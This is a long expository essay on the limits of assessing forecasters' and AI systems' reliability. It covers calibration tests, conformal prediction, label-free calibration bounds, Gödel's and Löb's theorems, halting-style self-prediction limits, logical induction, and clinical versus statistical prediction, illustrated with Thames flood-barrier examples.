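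Several tests get round the theorem, but each needs an extra assumption or extra information. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) describes a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot cheat if everyone knows the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same outcomes is equally probable. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) describes one that needs no such knowledge, but it also uses the forecasts that the forecaster would have made if events had gone differently. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which no known method does efficiently. A tester can also compare two forecasters and find the better informed, provided one of them knows the true probabilities. If neither does, as could be the case with two AI systems advising London, both may still pass.

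Scores that reward knowledge as well as calibration are more useful in practice. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) recommend judging experts by the Brier score, because a forecaster can bring it to zero only by telling wet days from dry ones. They also found a way to correct a badly calibrated forecaster without losing what the forecaster knows. Their method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast, a kind of correction that Dawid's coherent Bayesian may not make. If it has rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, the corrected forecast is 40% the next time the forecaster says 70%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the full calibration error, whatever the weather.

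Calibration still has some value on its own. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) consider people who treat calibrated forecasts as true probabilities and act accordingly. Suppose the barrier's operators close it whenever closing looks better at the stated chance of flooding. Across all the days with the same forecast, always doing something else on those days would not have been noticeably better on average. This holds for any way of valuing the outcomes, as long as gains and losses have a limit. But the result applies to long sequences of similar decisions, so it doesn't cover a one-time decision such as London's choice of its next barrier.

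### A margin of error from 99 labelled cases

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed conformal prediction, a method that adds a margin of error to the predictions of any system. It gives a useful guarantee without requiring any known probabilities, as long as labelled cases are available and the new case is exchangeable with them.

Suppose a system predicts the height of high tides on the Thames. Engineers take 99 past tides that were not used in its training and note how far off each prediction was. If the 90th smallest error is 22 centimetres, they report the system's prediction for the next tide plus or minus 22 centimetres.

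If the 99 old tides and the new one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are put in order. The margin covers the new tide if its error takes one of the first 90 places, so the probability of coverage is 90/100. (Tied errors can only raise it.) With $n$ labelled cases and a tolerated failure rate $\alpha$, the engineers use the $k$th smallest error, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up, and

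$$P(\text{the margin covers the new case}) \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

At least nine cases are necessary for a 90% margin, because with eight the formula calls for a ninth error that nobody has measured.

The guarantee holds even if the system predicts poorly, but the margin is then wide. The guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of 99 tides the engineers might have drawn, so the true coverage of their 22-centimetre margin may be somewhat more or less than 90%. About 6% of such sets would give a margin that covers fewer than 85% of later tides. With 999 tides instead of 99, the typical deviation from 90% falls from three percentage points to about one. The guarantee no longer holds if the sea rises or the tides change, because the earlier and later tides are then not exchangeable.

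### Why the guarantee cannot cover each case

Coverage of 90% overall can hide large differences between kinds of tide. If one tide in ten is a storm surge, the margin might cover 95% of ordinary tides and only 45% of surges, and overall coverage would still be 90%. The engineers would much rather have 90% coverage for each kind of tide, or better still for each tide given its wind, pressure and season.

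Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can promise this usefully when the conditions vary continuously and nobody makes assumptions about how they affect the outcome. The idea of the proof is to change the world where nobody has looked:

1. Suppose a method promises 90% coverage for every exact combination of conditions, in every possible world.
2. Pick one combination of wind and pressure. Imagine a second world that is the same as ours except for conditions extremely close to that combination, where the tide reaches some other height, perhaps 20 metres.
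3. Make the altered region so small that 99 past tides will almost certainly contain none from inside it. The engineers then have the same data in both worlds, and the method gives them the same range of heights.
4. The promise also applies in the second world, so the range must include 20 metres about 90% of the time. The same reasoning works for 30 metres, or for any other height.

The method can meet its guarantee only by giving ranges that are infinitely wide on average. The theorem covers methods that make no assumptions about the world, so such a method cannot use physics to rule out a 30-metre tide.

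In 2021, Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani examined a weaker guarantee, which requires 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases, however the group is defined. An ordinary 99% margin achieves this because it misses only 1% of all cases. Even if every miss falls in one group with a tenth of the cases, that is only 10% of the group. They proved that no method can do much better than this crude solution. With 99 tides, a 99% margin is the largest recorded error. For groups as small as one case in a hundred, the margin must be 99.9%, which requires at least 999 labelled cases.

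Engineers who know in advance which groups matter can do better by calibrating each one separately. For example, they could use 99 past surges to compute a margin for surges alone. But they need enough labelled examples from each group, and under deep uncertainty the important group may be one that nobody has listed.

### Training a system to report its own ignorance

A system might instead learn to express how little it knows. It would report a wide range of possible probabilities for the untested coin and a narrow range for the one tossed a hundred times. Machine learning researchers call this a second-order prediction, and several have tried to train systems to make it by minimising a loss, which is a score for errors.

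Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman showed in 2022 that common losses of this kind fail. Take the Brier score averaged over the spread of probabilities that the system reports. If the spread has mean $m$ and variance $v$, and the outcome is $y$, the loss is

$$(m-y)^2 + v$$

A system that has no information about the coin and reports an even spread from 0 to 1 has a loss of 0.25 + 0.083, or about 0.33. If it reports with certainty that the probability is exactly 50%, its loss is only 0.25. Training therefore pushes it towards reporting certainty that its information doesn't support. Researchers can add a bonus for wide spreads, but how much ignorance the system reports then depends on the size of the bonus.

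In 2023 the three argued that choosing a different loss would not fix the problem. A system that is sure a coin is fair and a system that has no idea of its bias both give heads a 50% chance. If a loss depends only on the report and one toss, any given report has the same expected loss for both systems. No such loss can therefore make honesty the uniquely best policy for each of them. Proper scoring rules do this for ordinary probabilities, but they have no counterpart for reports of how uncertain a system is about those probabilities.

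Repeated tosses of the same coin would help. Someone sure the coin is fair gives two heads a chance of 1/4, while someone who spreads belief evenly over all possible biases gives it 1/3, so a score can reward the better forecast. But most real cases occur only once. The result also doesn't apply to Bayesian methods, which derive the spread from a starting assumption instead of from a loss, so the quality of the spread depends on that assumption.

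### Estimating calibration without labels

Wang (2026), in the preprint *The Verification Tax*, offers a proof that a system cannot measure its own calibration error without labels. The theorem covers any method that uses only questions, the system's answers and confidence, and other signals computed from the model, such as whether repeated answers agree. Wang extends it to methods that use a second model as a judge.

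The proof compares two worlds in which the system gives the same answers with the same confidence. It is calibrated in one world and badly miscalibrated in the other. A method without labels has the same data in both worlds, so it gives the same estimate of calibration error. In one or both worlds, that estimate must be wrong by at least half the difference between the two calibration errors. Asking more questions or using more computing power does not lower this minimum.

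Wang puts the unavoidable error at 1/2, which is too high. The proof requires a case where the share of right answers exceeds the stated confidence by 100 percentage points. This is impossible for a system with 90% confidence, because it would have to be right 190% of the time. The argument still works with a smaller error. Answers given with 90% confidence might be right 90% of the time or never, and the unavoidable error is half that difference, or 0.45. At 50% confidence, it is 0.25.

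The theorem is also a worst-case result. No label-free estimate is safe in every conceivable world, which is a weaker claim than Wang's that self-evaluation provides "exactly zero information about calibration". Developers who know from earlier tests that similar systems are overconfident by ten points can make a decent guess about a new one, but that guess relies on the labels from those tests and on the new system being similar.

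The two worlds must also contain the same questions with different right answers. This is possible for a question about sea level in 2080 but not for a sum, because a judge who can add will find the right answer from the question alone and so create a label. Wang's claim that the limit holds for any judge, however capable, is therefore too strong for questions that a judge can work out.

Logic provides another exception. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, studies systems that answer related questions one at a time. Suppose a system gives "this message is a complaint" an average probability of 0.62 and "this message is not a complaint" an average of 0.50. The true frequencies must add up to 1, but these averages add up to 1.12, so we know without reading any messages that the two calibration errors must average at least 0.06. Kato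 studied four systems on two datasets. Seven of the eight combinations reached the final test, and all seven showed provable miscalibration of between 0.029 and 0.194.

The method can refute a claim of calibration, but, as Kato stresses, finding no contradiction does not confirm the claim. For example, a system that gives every message a 90% probability of being a complaint and a 10% probability of not being one passes every check of this kind, even if no message is a complaint.

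A system's confidence can still be useful. Wang tested three language models on MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice questions) and found that answers given with more confidence were more often right, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.95. This is compatible with the theorem. A system could be right 70% of the time when it states 90%, and 40% of the time when it states 60%. Its confidence would sort good answers from bad ones well but be 20 points too high throughout, and nobody could detect that error without labels.

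Wang also reports that confidence usually failed to predict the size of the calibration gap, but this evidence is weak. Judging from the published figures, some of the correlations used only three groups of answers, too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship. One model also scored zero on WinoGrande, a two-option test where guessing would get half the questions right. This suggests that the experiment misread the model's answers.

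### How many labels it takes

Collecting labels solves the problem in principle, but calibration needs more of them than accuracy does. Accuracy is a single proportion, whereas calibration requires a comparison at each level of confidence. According to Wang, the smallest calibration error that a test can reliably measure shrinks in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{L\,\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $m$ is the number of labelled cases, $\varepsilon$ is the system's error rate and $L$ limits how abruptly the calibration gap can change as confidence changes. Halving the limit takes eight times as many labels. For a model that gets 16% of MMLU wrong, Wang puts the limit at about 0.028 for calibration and 0.006 for accuracy. The first number is only a rough guide, because the theory fixes how fast the limit shrinks but not its exact size. Testers who can choose which confidence levels to examine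 need fewer labels.

Rare errors are expensive to rule out even when accuracy is all that matters. Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a system errs in fewer than 0.1% of cases. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases would be $0.999^n$. The developer needs this to be at most 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

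To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs 2,995 labelled cases without an error. If the system makes one error, the requirement rises to about 4,740 cases. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 error-free cases. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would pass the 2,995-case test only 22% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample of those the system will handle in use, and that each label is correct. Several near-copies of one case provide little more evidence than a single case. For forecasts of daily tides, the Environment Agency could collect 3,000 labels in a few years. But the existing barrier's standard is protection against a one-in-1,000-year event, and it would take 2,995 years without a failure to confirm an annual failure rate below 0.1% from the record alone.

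## What logic and computability prove about self-assessment

Nobody can wait 2,995 years for a barrier's safety record, so it would help if a system could prove from its own design that it is reliable. Logicians have shown that a system cannot prove that its own proofs are trustworthy even in mathematics, where this should be easiest because a machine can check every step of a proof and needs no new data. Computer scientists have found related limits on programs that predict what programs will do.

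### Proving that one's own proofs are right

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can apply and check. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is an example. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as numbers, which lets a system of arithmetic prove things about its own proofs.

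Let $\vdash A$ mean that the system proves $A$. Let $\Box A$ be the statement, in the system's own language, that it proves $A$, and let $\bot$ stand for 0 = 1. The system's consistency is then the statement $\neg\Box\bot$, "I do not prove 0 = 1". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove $\neg\Box\bot$. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general result:

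$$\text{if } \vdash \Box A \to A, \text{ then } \vdash A$$

A system can prove "if $A$ is provable in this system, then $A$ is true" only if it can also prove $A$. The proof follows the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* and starts from a system that proves $\Box A \to A$ for some statement $A$.

1. Gödel's coding makes it possible to build a sentence $S$ that is provably equivalent to "if I prove $S$, then $A$", or $\Box S \to A$.
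2. If the system proves $S$, it also proves that it proves $S$, because it can check its own proof. From $S$ and $\Box S$ it gets $A$. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box S \to \Box A$.
3. By assumption it proves $\Box A \to A$. Putting the two together, it proves $\Box S \to A$.
4. But $\Box S \to A$ is equivalent to $S$, so it proves $S$.
5. Having proved $S$, it also proves $\Box S$.
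6. From steps 3 and 5, it proves $A$.

Now let $A$ be 0 = 1. A system that proved "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would also prove 0 = 1, so no consistent system can prove that conditional. A consistent system also can't prove the general claim "whatever this system proves is true", because the conditional is one case of it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows too, because a system that could prove that it never proves 0 = 1 could also prove the conditional.

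A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent. Similarly, Dawid's coherent forecaster was certain of her calibration however bad her starting beliefs were.

The theorem concerns only what a system can prove about itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that for many theories, mathematicians can give a convincing proof of consistency by other means. They can also add the statement that a theory is consistent as a new axiom. The enlarged system then proves that the old one is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency, and the same happens after every further addition. Gödel's theorems do not apply to some useful theories. Alfred Tarski showed in 1948, for example, that a mechanical method can decide every statement of elementary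 Euclidean geometry.

### A program that does the opposite of the forecast

The software that controls a flood barrier must finish its calculations before the tide arrives, so engineers might want an AI system to check that a program always stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this check correctly for every program. His argument uses a program that contains its own predictor.

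Suppose a program called Predict reads the code of any other program and answers "halts", "runs forever" or "don't know". A second program, Contrary, contains a full copy of Predict and runs it on Contrary's own code. If Predict answers "halts", Contrary loops forever. If Predict gives any other answer, Contrary stops.

| Predict's answer about Contrary | What Contrary does | Result |
|---|---|---|
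| "halts" | runs forever | wrong |
| "runs forever" | stops | wrong |
| "don't know" | stops | no error, but no forecast |
| none, because Predict never finishes | runs forever | no forecast |

A faster computer doesn't help, because Contrary always runs the whole of Predict first. The same argument applies to a system that has to forecast its own next action. If it is instructed to predict whether it will close the gates and then do the opposite, no prediction it makes can be right. Oakes used the same idea to spoil a forecaster's calibration, with weather that turned wet whenever the forecast chance of rain was low.

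Other observers have no such difficulty. Anyone who can run Predict on Contrary and read the answer knows at once what Contrary will do.

### Accurate, trusted and at human level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use this construction to argue that an AI system cannot have three desirable properties at once. They define them as follows:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain.
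- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest case, Predict always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. If it is accurate, it cannot answer "halts" about Contrary, because Contrary would then run forever. It must give some other answer, and Contrary will then halt. A person who trusts Predict can conclude from this reasoning that Contrary halts, but Predict can never output that conclusion. So if Predict is accurate and trusted, it does not reason at human level.

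The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes never finish. There, the constructed program checks a record of the system's run instead of running the system. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning problems, and to checking whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. They also give a version with a time limit. For any number of steps $T$, there is a program that does not stop within $T$ steps, and a person can show this in a few lines. An accurate system has to answer "don't know" about that program unless it runs for nearly $T$ steps itself. Developers could train a new version of the system to handle the program, but somebody could then write another program aimed at the new version.

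The result depends heavily on trust, because the person's proof assumes that Predict is accurate. Under the definition, she may assume this because of a few successful tests, or by mistake. If Predict has an undiscovered fault and answers "halts", Contrary will loop and her conclusion will be false. Predict could reason from the same premise to the same conclusion, and the only reason it cannot announce that conclusion is that doing so would make the conclusion false. A second AI system that trusted Predict could give the right answer as easily as a person could, so the theorem shows a difference between a system and its observers, not between machines and people.

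The same problem can arise for people. Suppose a program stops at noon unless Anna has typed "it will stop", in which case it runs forever. If Anna never makes a false statement and her colleagues trust her, they can prove that the program will stop, but she can never type this without making it false. By Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, Anna doesn't reason at human level either. They say they don't aim to show that human reasoning is strictly superior.

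### Calibrated answers do not escape

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that only have to be calibrated, under the paper's own definition. Such a system may answer differently each time it runs. If it answers "halts" in some share $p$ of its runs on a program, the program's true chance of halting must be within 0.25 of $p$, and the same must hold for "does not halt" and the chance of not halting.

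The new program runs the system on its own code repeatedly until it determines with 99% confidence whether $p$ is above or below one half. It then loops forever if $p$ seems to be above one half and stops if $p$ seems to be below.

| Share $p$ of runs that answer "halts" | True chance that the program halts | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | at most 0.01 | more than 0.49 |
| exactly 0.5 | at most 0.1 | at least 0.4 |
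| above 0 but below 0.5 | at least 0.99 | more than 0.49 |
| 0 | at least 0.99 | the system never claims that it halts |

In the second row, the program has no difference to find, so it usually samples forever. The first three rows all break the limit of 0.25, so a calibrated system can never answer "halts" about this program, although the program provably halts with probability at least 0.99. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system must abstain every time, but their proof rules out only the answer "halts". The true chance of not halting is at most 0.01, so a system could answer "does not halt" in up to 26% of runs and still meet their definition.

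Their definition is much stricter than the ordinary one because it applies to every program separately. The ordinary definition only requires errors to cancel out over many answers, which is why Foster and Vohra's randomising forecaster could satisfy it. If a system gives 100 programs a 90% chance of halting and one of them is a troublemaker, that program changes the observed frequency of halting by only one percentage point.

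The other theorems also concern particular hard cases and don't establish average accuracy. A system that fails only on Contrary in a set of a million programs has an error rate of one in a million. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case, but add that programs which call the AI system checking them may not be far-fetched once such systems have general abilities. An attacker would have a reason to write such a program, but the engineers who write London's gate software would not. Their uncertainty about the sea in 2120 has nothing to do with programs that refer to themselves.

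### Situations that arrive looking the same

A simpler limit depends on what reaches a system in the first place. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, sorts situations into groups that a system receives as identical. Let $P(s)$ be what the system receives in situation $s$, and let $g$ be any calculation it performs on that. Then

$$\text{if } P(s_1) = P(s_2), \text{ then } g(P(s_1)) = g(P(s_2))$$

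A self-assessment is one such calculation, so it must be the same in both situations.

Suppose a tide gauge cannot read above 6 metres, so it records surges of 6.1 and 7 metres as 6. A system that relies only on the gauge will give both surges the same forecast with the same confidence. If the two surges call for different responses, the system will get at least one of them wrong, and it cannot flag its forecast for the larger surge as the less reliable one.

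This is close to a tautology, and it holds only when the two situations arrive separately, as Mahran points out. If an engineer tells the system that the gauge stops at 6 metres, that is a new input, and the system can then report that a reading of 6 might mean anything higher. It can report this blind spot but still can't identify which surges are affected.

A system with a blind spot can also still be calibrated. If water overtops the walls in 40% of the surges that produce a reading of 6, the system can forecast a 40% chance of overtopping for each of them. It will then be calibrated but have no resolution among those surges, like forecaster A, who gave every day the same chance of rain.

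Mahran's result applies to people as much as to machines. An engineer who sees only the gauge is no better off than the system, but one who can also see the river is better off. A language model that can repeat a prompt word for word must distinguish it from every other prompt. With such a model, the important distinctions may be lost earlier, when somebody summarizes an estuary's conditions in a page of text.

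### Coming to trust one's later beliefs

A reasoner that gives up certainty can have much of what Löb's theorem forbids. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises it daily, while a separate, slow process proves theorems. Ordinary probability theory rules out such a reasoner because it requires anyone who accepts the axioms to be certain at once of everything that follows from them, including the 87,653rd digit of π.

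Garrabrant and colleagues replace that requirement with a weaker one. They treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices are acceptable if no trader using a strategy that a reasonably fast program can compute could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. This condition relaxes the old argument that incoherent beliefs lead to a guaranteed loss. Their algorithm meets it by simulating traders and setting prices that leave them almost nothing to gain.

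Many good properties follow from this condition. Suppose a simple program generates true statements that take a very long time to prove. If the reasoner kept pricing them too low, a trader could buy every ticket and collect once the statements were proved. The condition rules this out, so the reasoner learns to believe such statements long before anyone has proved them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved conjectures.

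The reasoner can also handle a version of Contrary. Consider the statement "today I will give this statement a probability below 80%". The statement would be false if the reasoner gave it 90% and true if it gave it 10%. Over a long series of such statements, the reasoner's probability settles so close to 80% that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below. The share of these statements that turn out true keeps returning to about 80%, so the reasoner doesn't need to abstain.

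The theorem about self-trust has, roughly, the form

$$P_{\text{now}}(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) > p) \gtrsim p$$

If the reasoner learns that it will later give $A$ a probability above 95%, it gives $A$ at least about 95% now, even if it had thought $A$ unlikely. This has the same form as Löb's "if I prove $A$, then $A$ is true", with high confidence in place of proof.

Self-trust requires more than expecting one's probability to stay the same on average. The 2017 account describes a reasoner who gives a statement 50% probability and expects to learn whether it is true and then believe the opposite. Its expected later probability is also 50%, yet it expects to end up wrong every time. The self-trust theorem rules this out.

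The formula is only approximate because an exact version would be false. The statement "I will later give this statement a probability below 50%" is a counterexample. If the reasoner learned that its later probability would be 50% or more, it would know the statement was false and should give it a probability near zero. The theorem therefore uses a blurred threshold, so the reasoner learns its later probability only approximately.

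This is compatible with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The reasoner becomes nearly certain that no contradiction will turn up in proofs of any particular length that a program can specify, but the probability it assigns to its axioms being consistent never approaches 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its guarantees hold in the limit, with poor bounds on how long they take to apply. The algorithm's self-trust also depends on theorems that eventually settle its bets, serving as labels, and no theorem will settle a bet on an empirical question such as the height of the Thames in 2120.

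### Whether people are exempt

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 argued that Gödel's results show that human minds are more than machines. For any suitable formal system, Gödel constructed a sentence $G$ that is equivalent to "this system does not prove $G$". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove $G$, so $G$ is true. Lucas and Penrose held that people can see that $G$ is true, although no machine following that system's rules can prove it.

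Critics object that people see only that $G$ is true if the system is consistent. The system can prove that conditional too, because it is a step in Gödel's argument for the second theorem. To conclude that $G$ is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. If the system were a complete description of her own mathematical reasoning, she would have to know that her reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Panigrahy and Sharan note that people cannot be certain of that either, and the objection goes back to Turing.

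Gödel himself was more cautious. He said in a 1951 lecture that nobody can consistently claim to perceive that a well-defined set of axioms is correct and also believe that it contains all of mathematics. A person's mathematics could still follow a fixed set of axioms that she cannot recognise as correct. The critics' argument seems stronger. The theorem may not apply to people simply because their beliefs are inconsistent, as Savage's were until Allais questioned him in Paris, but that is no reason to trust their self-assessments more.

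## Human judgement against statistical rules

People and machines both fail to prove their own reliability, but their past predictions can be compared with what happened. Researchers have made such comparisons since the 1920s, mostly with statistical rules far simpler than any AI system. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 released prisoners by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and type of crime, weighed for or against each man's success on parole, and compared the result with the opinions of prison psychiatrists.

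Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the figures. When the count predicted success, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two psychiatrists. When it predicted failure, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists had set aside an unknown number of doubtful cases, while the count covered everyone.

### Meehl's comparison

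The psychologist Paul Meehl collected this study and others like it in a 1954 book. In each, a clinician and a rule predicted the same outcome. The clinician had all the data the rule used, and often more. Meehl wanted to know whether people should combine such data in their heads or with a formula.

In one of the studies, Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the first-term grades of 162 students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude score into a formula. Counsellors used the same two numbers, several more tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview with each student. For women, the formula's predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.70 and the counsellors' at 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. For men, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.35. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic)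 and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) call the men's difference statistically significant, but Meehl had written in his earlier book that it was not, which seems right for only 73 men. Even if the two methods are equally accurate, the formula is preferable because a clerk costs much less than counsellors.

Meehl counted between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better, and Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because of a statistical error. Meehl was cautious about the result because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and he knew little about how skilled the clinicians were. Some researchers had also tested a formula on the people whose data they had used to set its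 weights, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a later and much larger review, found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average in studies of health and behaviour. In an earlier summary of this work, Grove and Meehl reported that 64 of the 136 studies favoured the rule, 64 were roughly ties and 8 favoured the clinicians. A tie could still include a useful difference, because a rule that was right 59% of the time would have tied with a clinician who was right 50% of the time. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common. Training and experience made little difference to how well clinicians did against the rule.

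The review excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict but the rule had to answer every case. This was fair, because clinicians could otherwise have skipped the hardest cases, but it means the review did not test whether clinicians know when to withhold judgement.

### Why adding up works

Statistical rules have an advantage because they are free of the day-to-day noise in human judgement. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes experiments that isolate this advantage by replacing a judge with a formula fitted to the judge's own predictions. The formula weighs the evidence as the judge usually does, but without the variation. In one experiment, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the grades of 90 others, and every student's formula was more accurate than the student.

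Dawes and Bernard Corrigan then tried weights chosen at random. They fixed only the direction of each variable, so that a better test score always raised the prediction. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and the true outcome. The last column is for weights fitted to real outcomes and tested on new cases.

| What was predicted | Judges | Formula fitted to each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
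|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, so the judges' views on which variables mattered most added little. Equal weights did better than either. Random weights could match the judges' partly because quite different weights often give similar predictions. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.80.

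The variables must be on a common scale before they are added. Adding an admission test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would in effect ignore the grades. The sums in Grove and Meehl's review used raw scores, which may be why they, unlike Dawes, found that simple sums did relatively badly.

Dawes's results still leave people the important job of choosing the variables and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival when a formula combined them. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, illustrates the importance of choosing variables with a joke about predicting marital happiness from rainfall in Nigeria, which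 would not work with any choice of weights.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known objection to relying on rules alone. Suppose a rule gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he nearly always goes on this day of the week. Somebody who knows that he broke his leg this morning will make a better prediction. The rule doesn't account for broken legs, and nobody could list every such fact in advance. These facts may be common under deep uncertainty, so the objection would matter more there than in parole decisions.

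People who override a rule must also avoid seeing exceptions where there are none. Suppose a rule answers yes or no in 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A supervisor reverses 50 of its answers, only 10 of which were wrong. She corrects 10 errors and creates 40, so the number of errors rises to 130. Her overrides reduce errors only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks, compared with a tenth of all cases.

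In an early study by Richard Melton, counsellors who knew a formula's forecast of a student's grades still tended to predict them less accurately than the formula did, though the result was of borderline statistical significance.

In a more recent study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) examined bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. The data come from a single US city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have turned up in court, so the researchers developed a way to estimate accuracy without those outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most overrides were no better than random.

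Angelova and colleagues also report that the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges may be noticing relevant facts that the algorithm misses. Before letting only them overrule the algorithm, a court would need to know that they will keep outperforming it. Meehl raised this problem in 1954, when he asked whether the best clinician in a study was skilled or just the luckiest of a mediocre group.

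Algorithms are not always more accurate than people. In a randomised trial, giving judges a pretrial risk score did not make their cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judges with the score or a language model would have made the decisions less accurate. A court therefore has to test the accuracy of its algorithm against that of its own judges.

### Political experts

The rules in these studies were based on many similar cases, but political forecasters have fewer to learn from. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying how well experts forecast politics. Over about two decades he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They typically estimated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a country's debt staying about the same, rising or falling.

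Tetlock published the results in 2005. The experts did little better overall than assigning every possible answer the same probability. They did worse than simple rules that assumed the present state or recent trend would continue, and formal statistical models did better still. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than well-read outsiders. They were also overconfident. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain did not.

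In Tetlock's work on forecasting, experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory. This finding is in tension with the value Felin and Holweg place on strong beliefs that run ahead of the evidence, though they were writing about invention.

Simple extrapolation has an advantage in any study where most things stay much the same. It would have predicted the Soviet Union's survival every year and been wrong only in the year of the collapse. Many experts missed the collapse too, but a planner who cares mainly about such breaks from the trend learns little from accuracy averaged over thousands of questions about more stable situations.

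### Bias and variance

A more complex rule can fit the past better and still predict the future worse. Collins, in *Model complexity*, attributes much of Dawes's result to a trade-off between two sources of error. If researchers fit a rule to a random sample of past cases, its expected squared error on a new case is

$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{irreducible error}$$

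Bias is how far off the rule's predictions would be on average across all the samples the researchers might have drawn. Variance is how much the predictions would change from one sample to another. Irreducible error is the part of the outcome that no rule using those variables could predict.

Suppose there are ten variables, the irreducible error is 1, and using equal weights instead of the best ones adds 0.05 in squared bias. Fitted weights have no bias, but estimating them from $n$ past cases adds roughly $10/n$ in variance.

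| Past cases | Error with equal weights | Error with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 200 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 861 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

With these numbers, fitted weights need 20 cases per variable to match equal weights. Dawes gives 15 or 20 as a rule of thumb, and his own results mostly fit it. Equal weights predicted grades better, with 90 students and ten variables. Fitted weights were clearly better only for psychiatric diagnosis, with 861 patients and eleven test scores.

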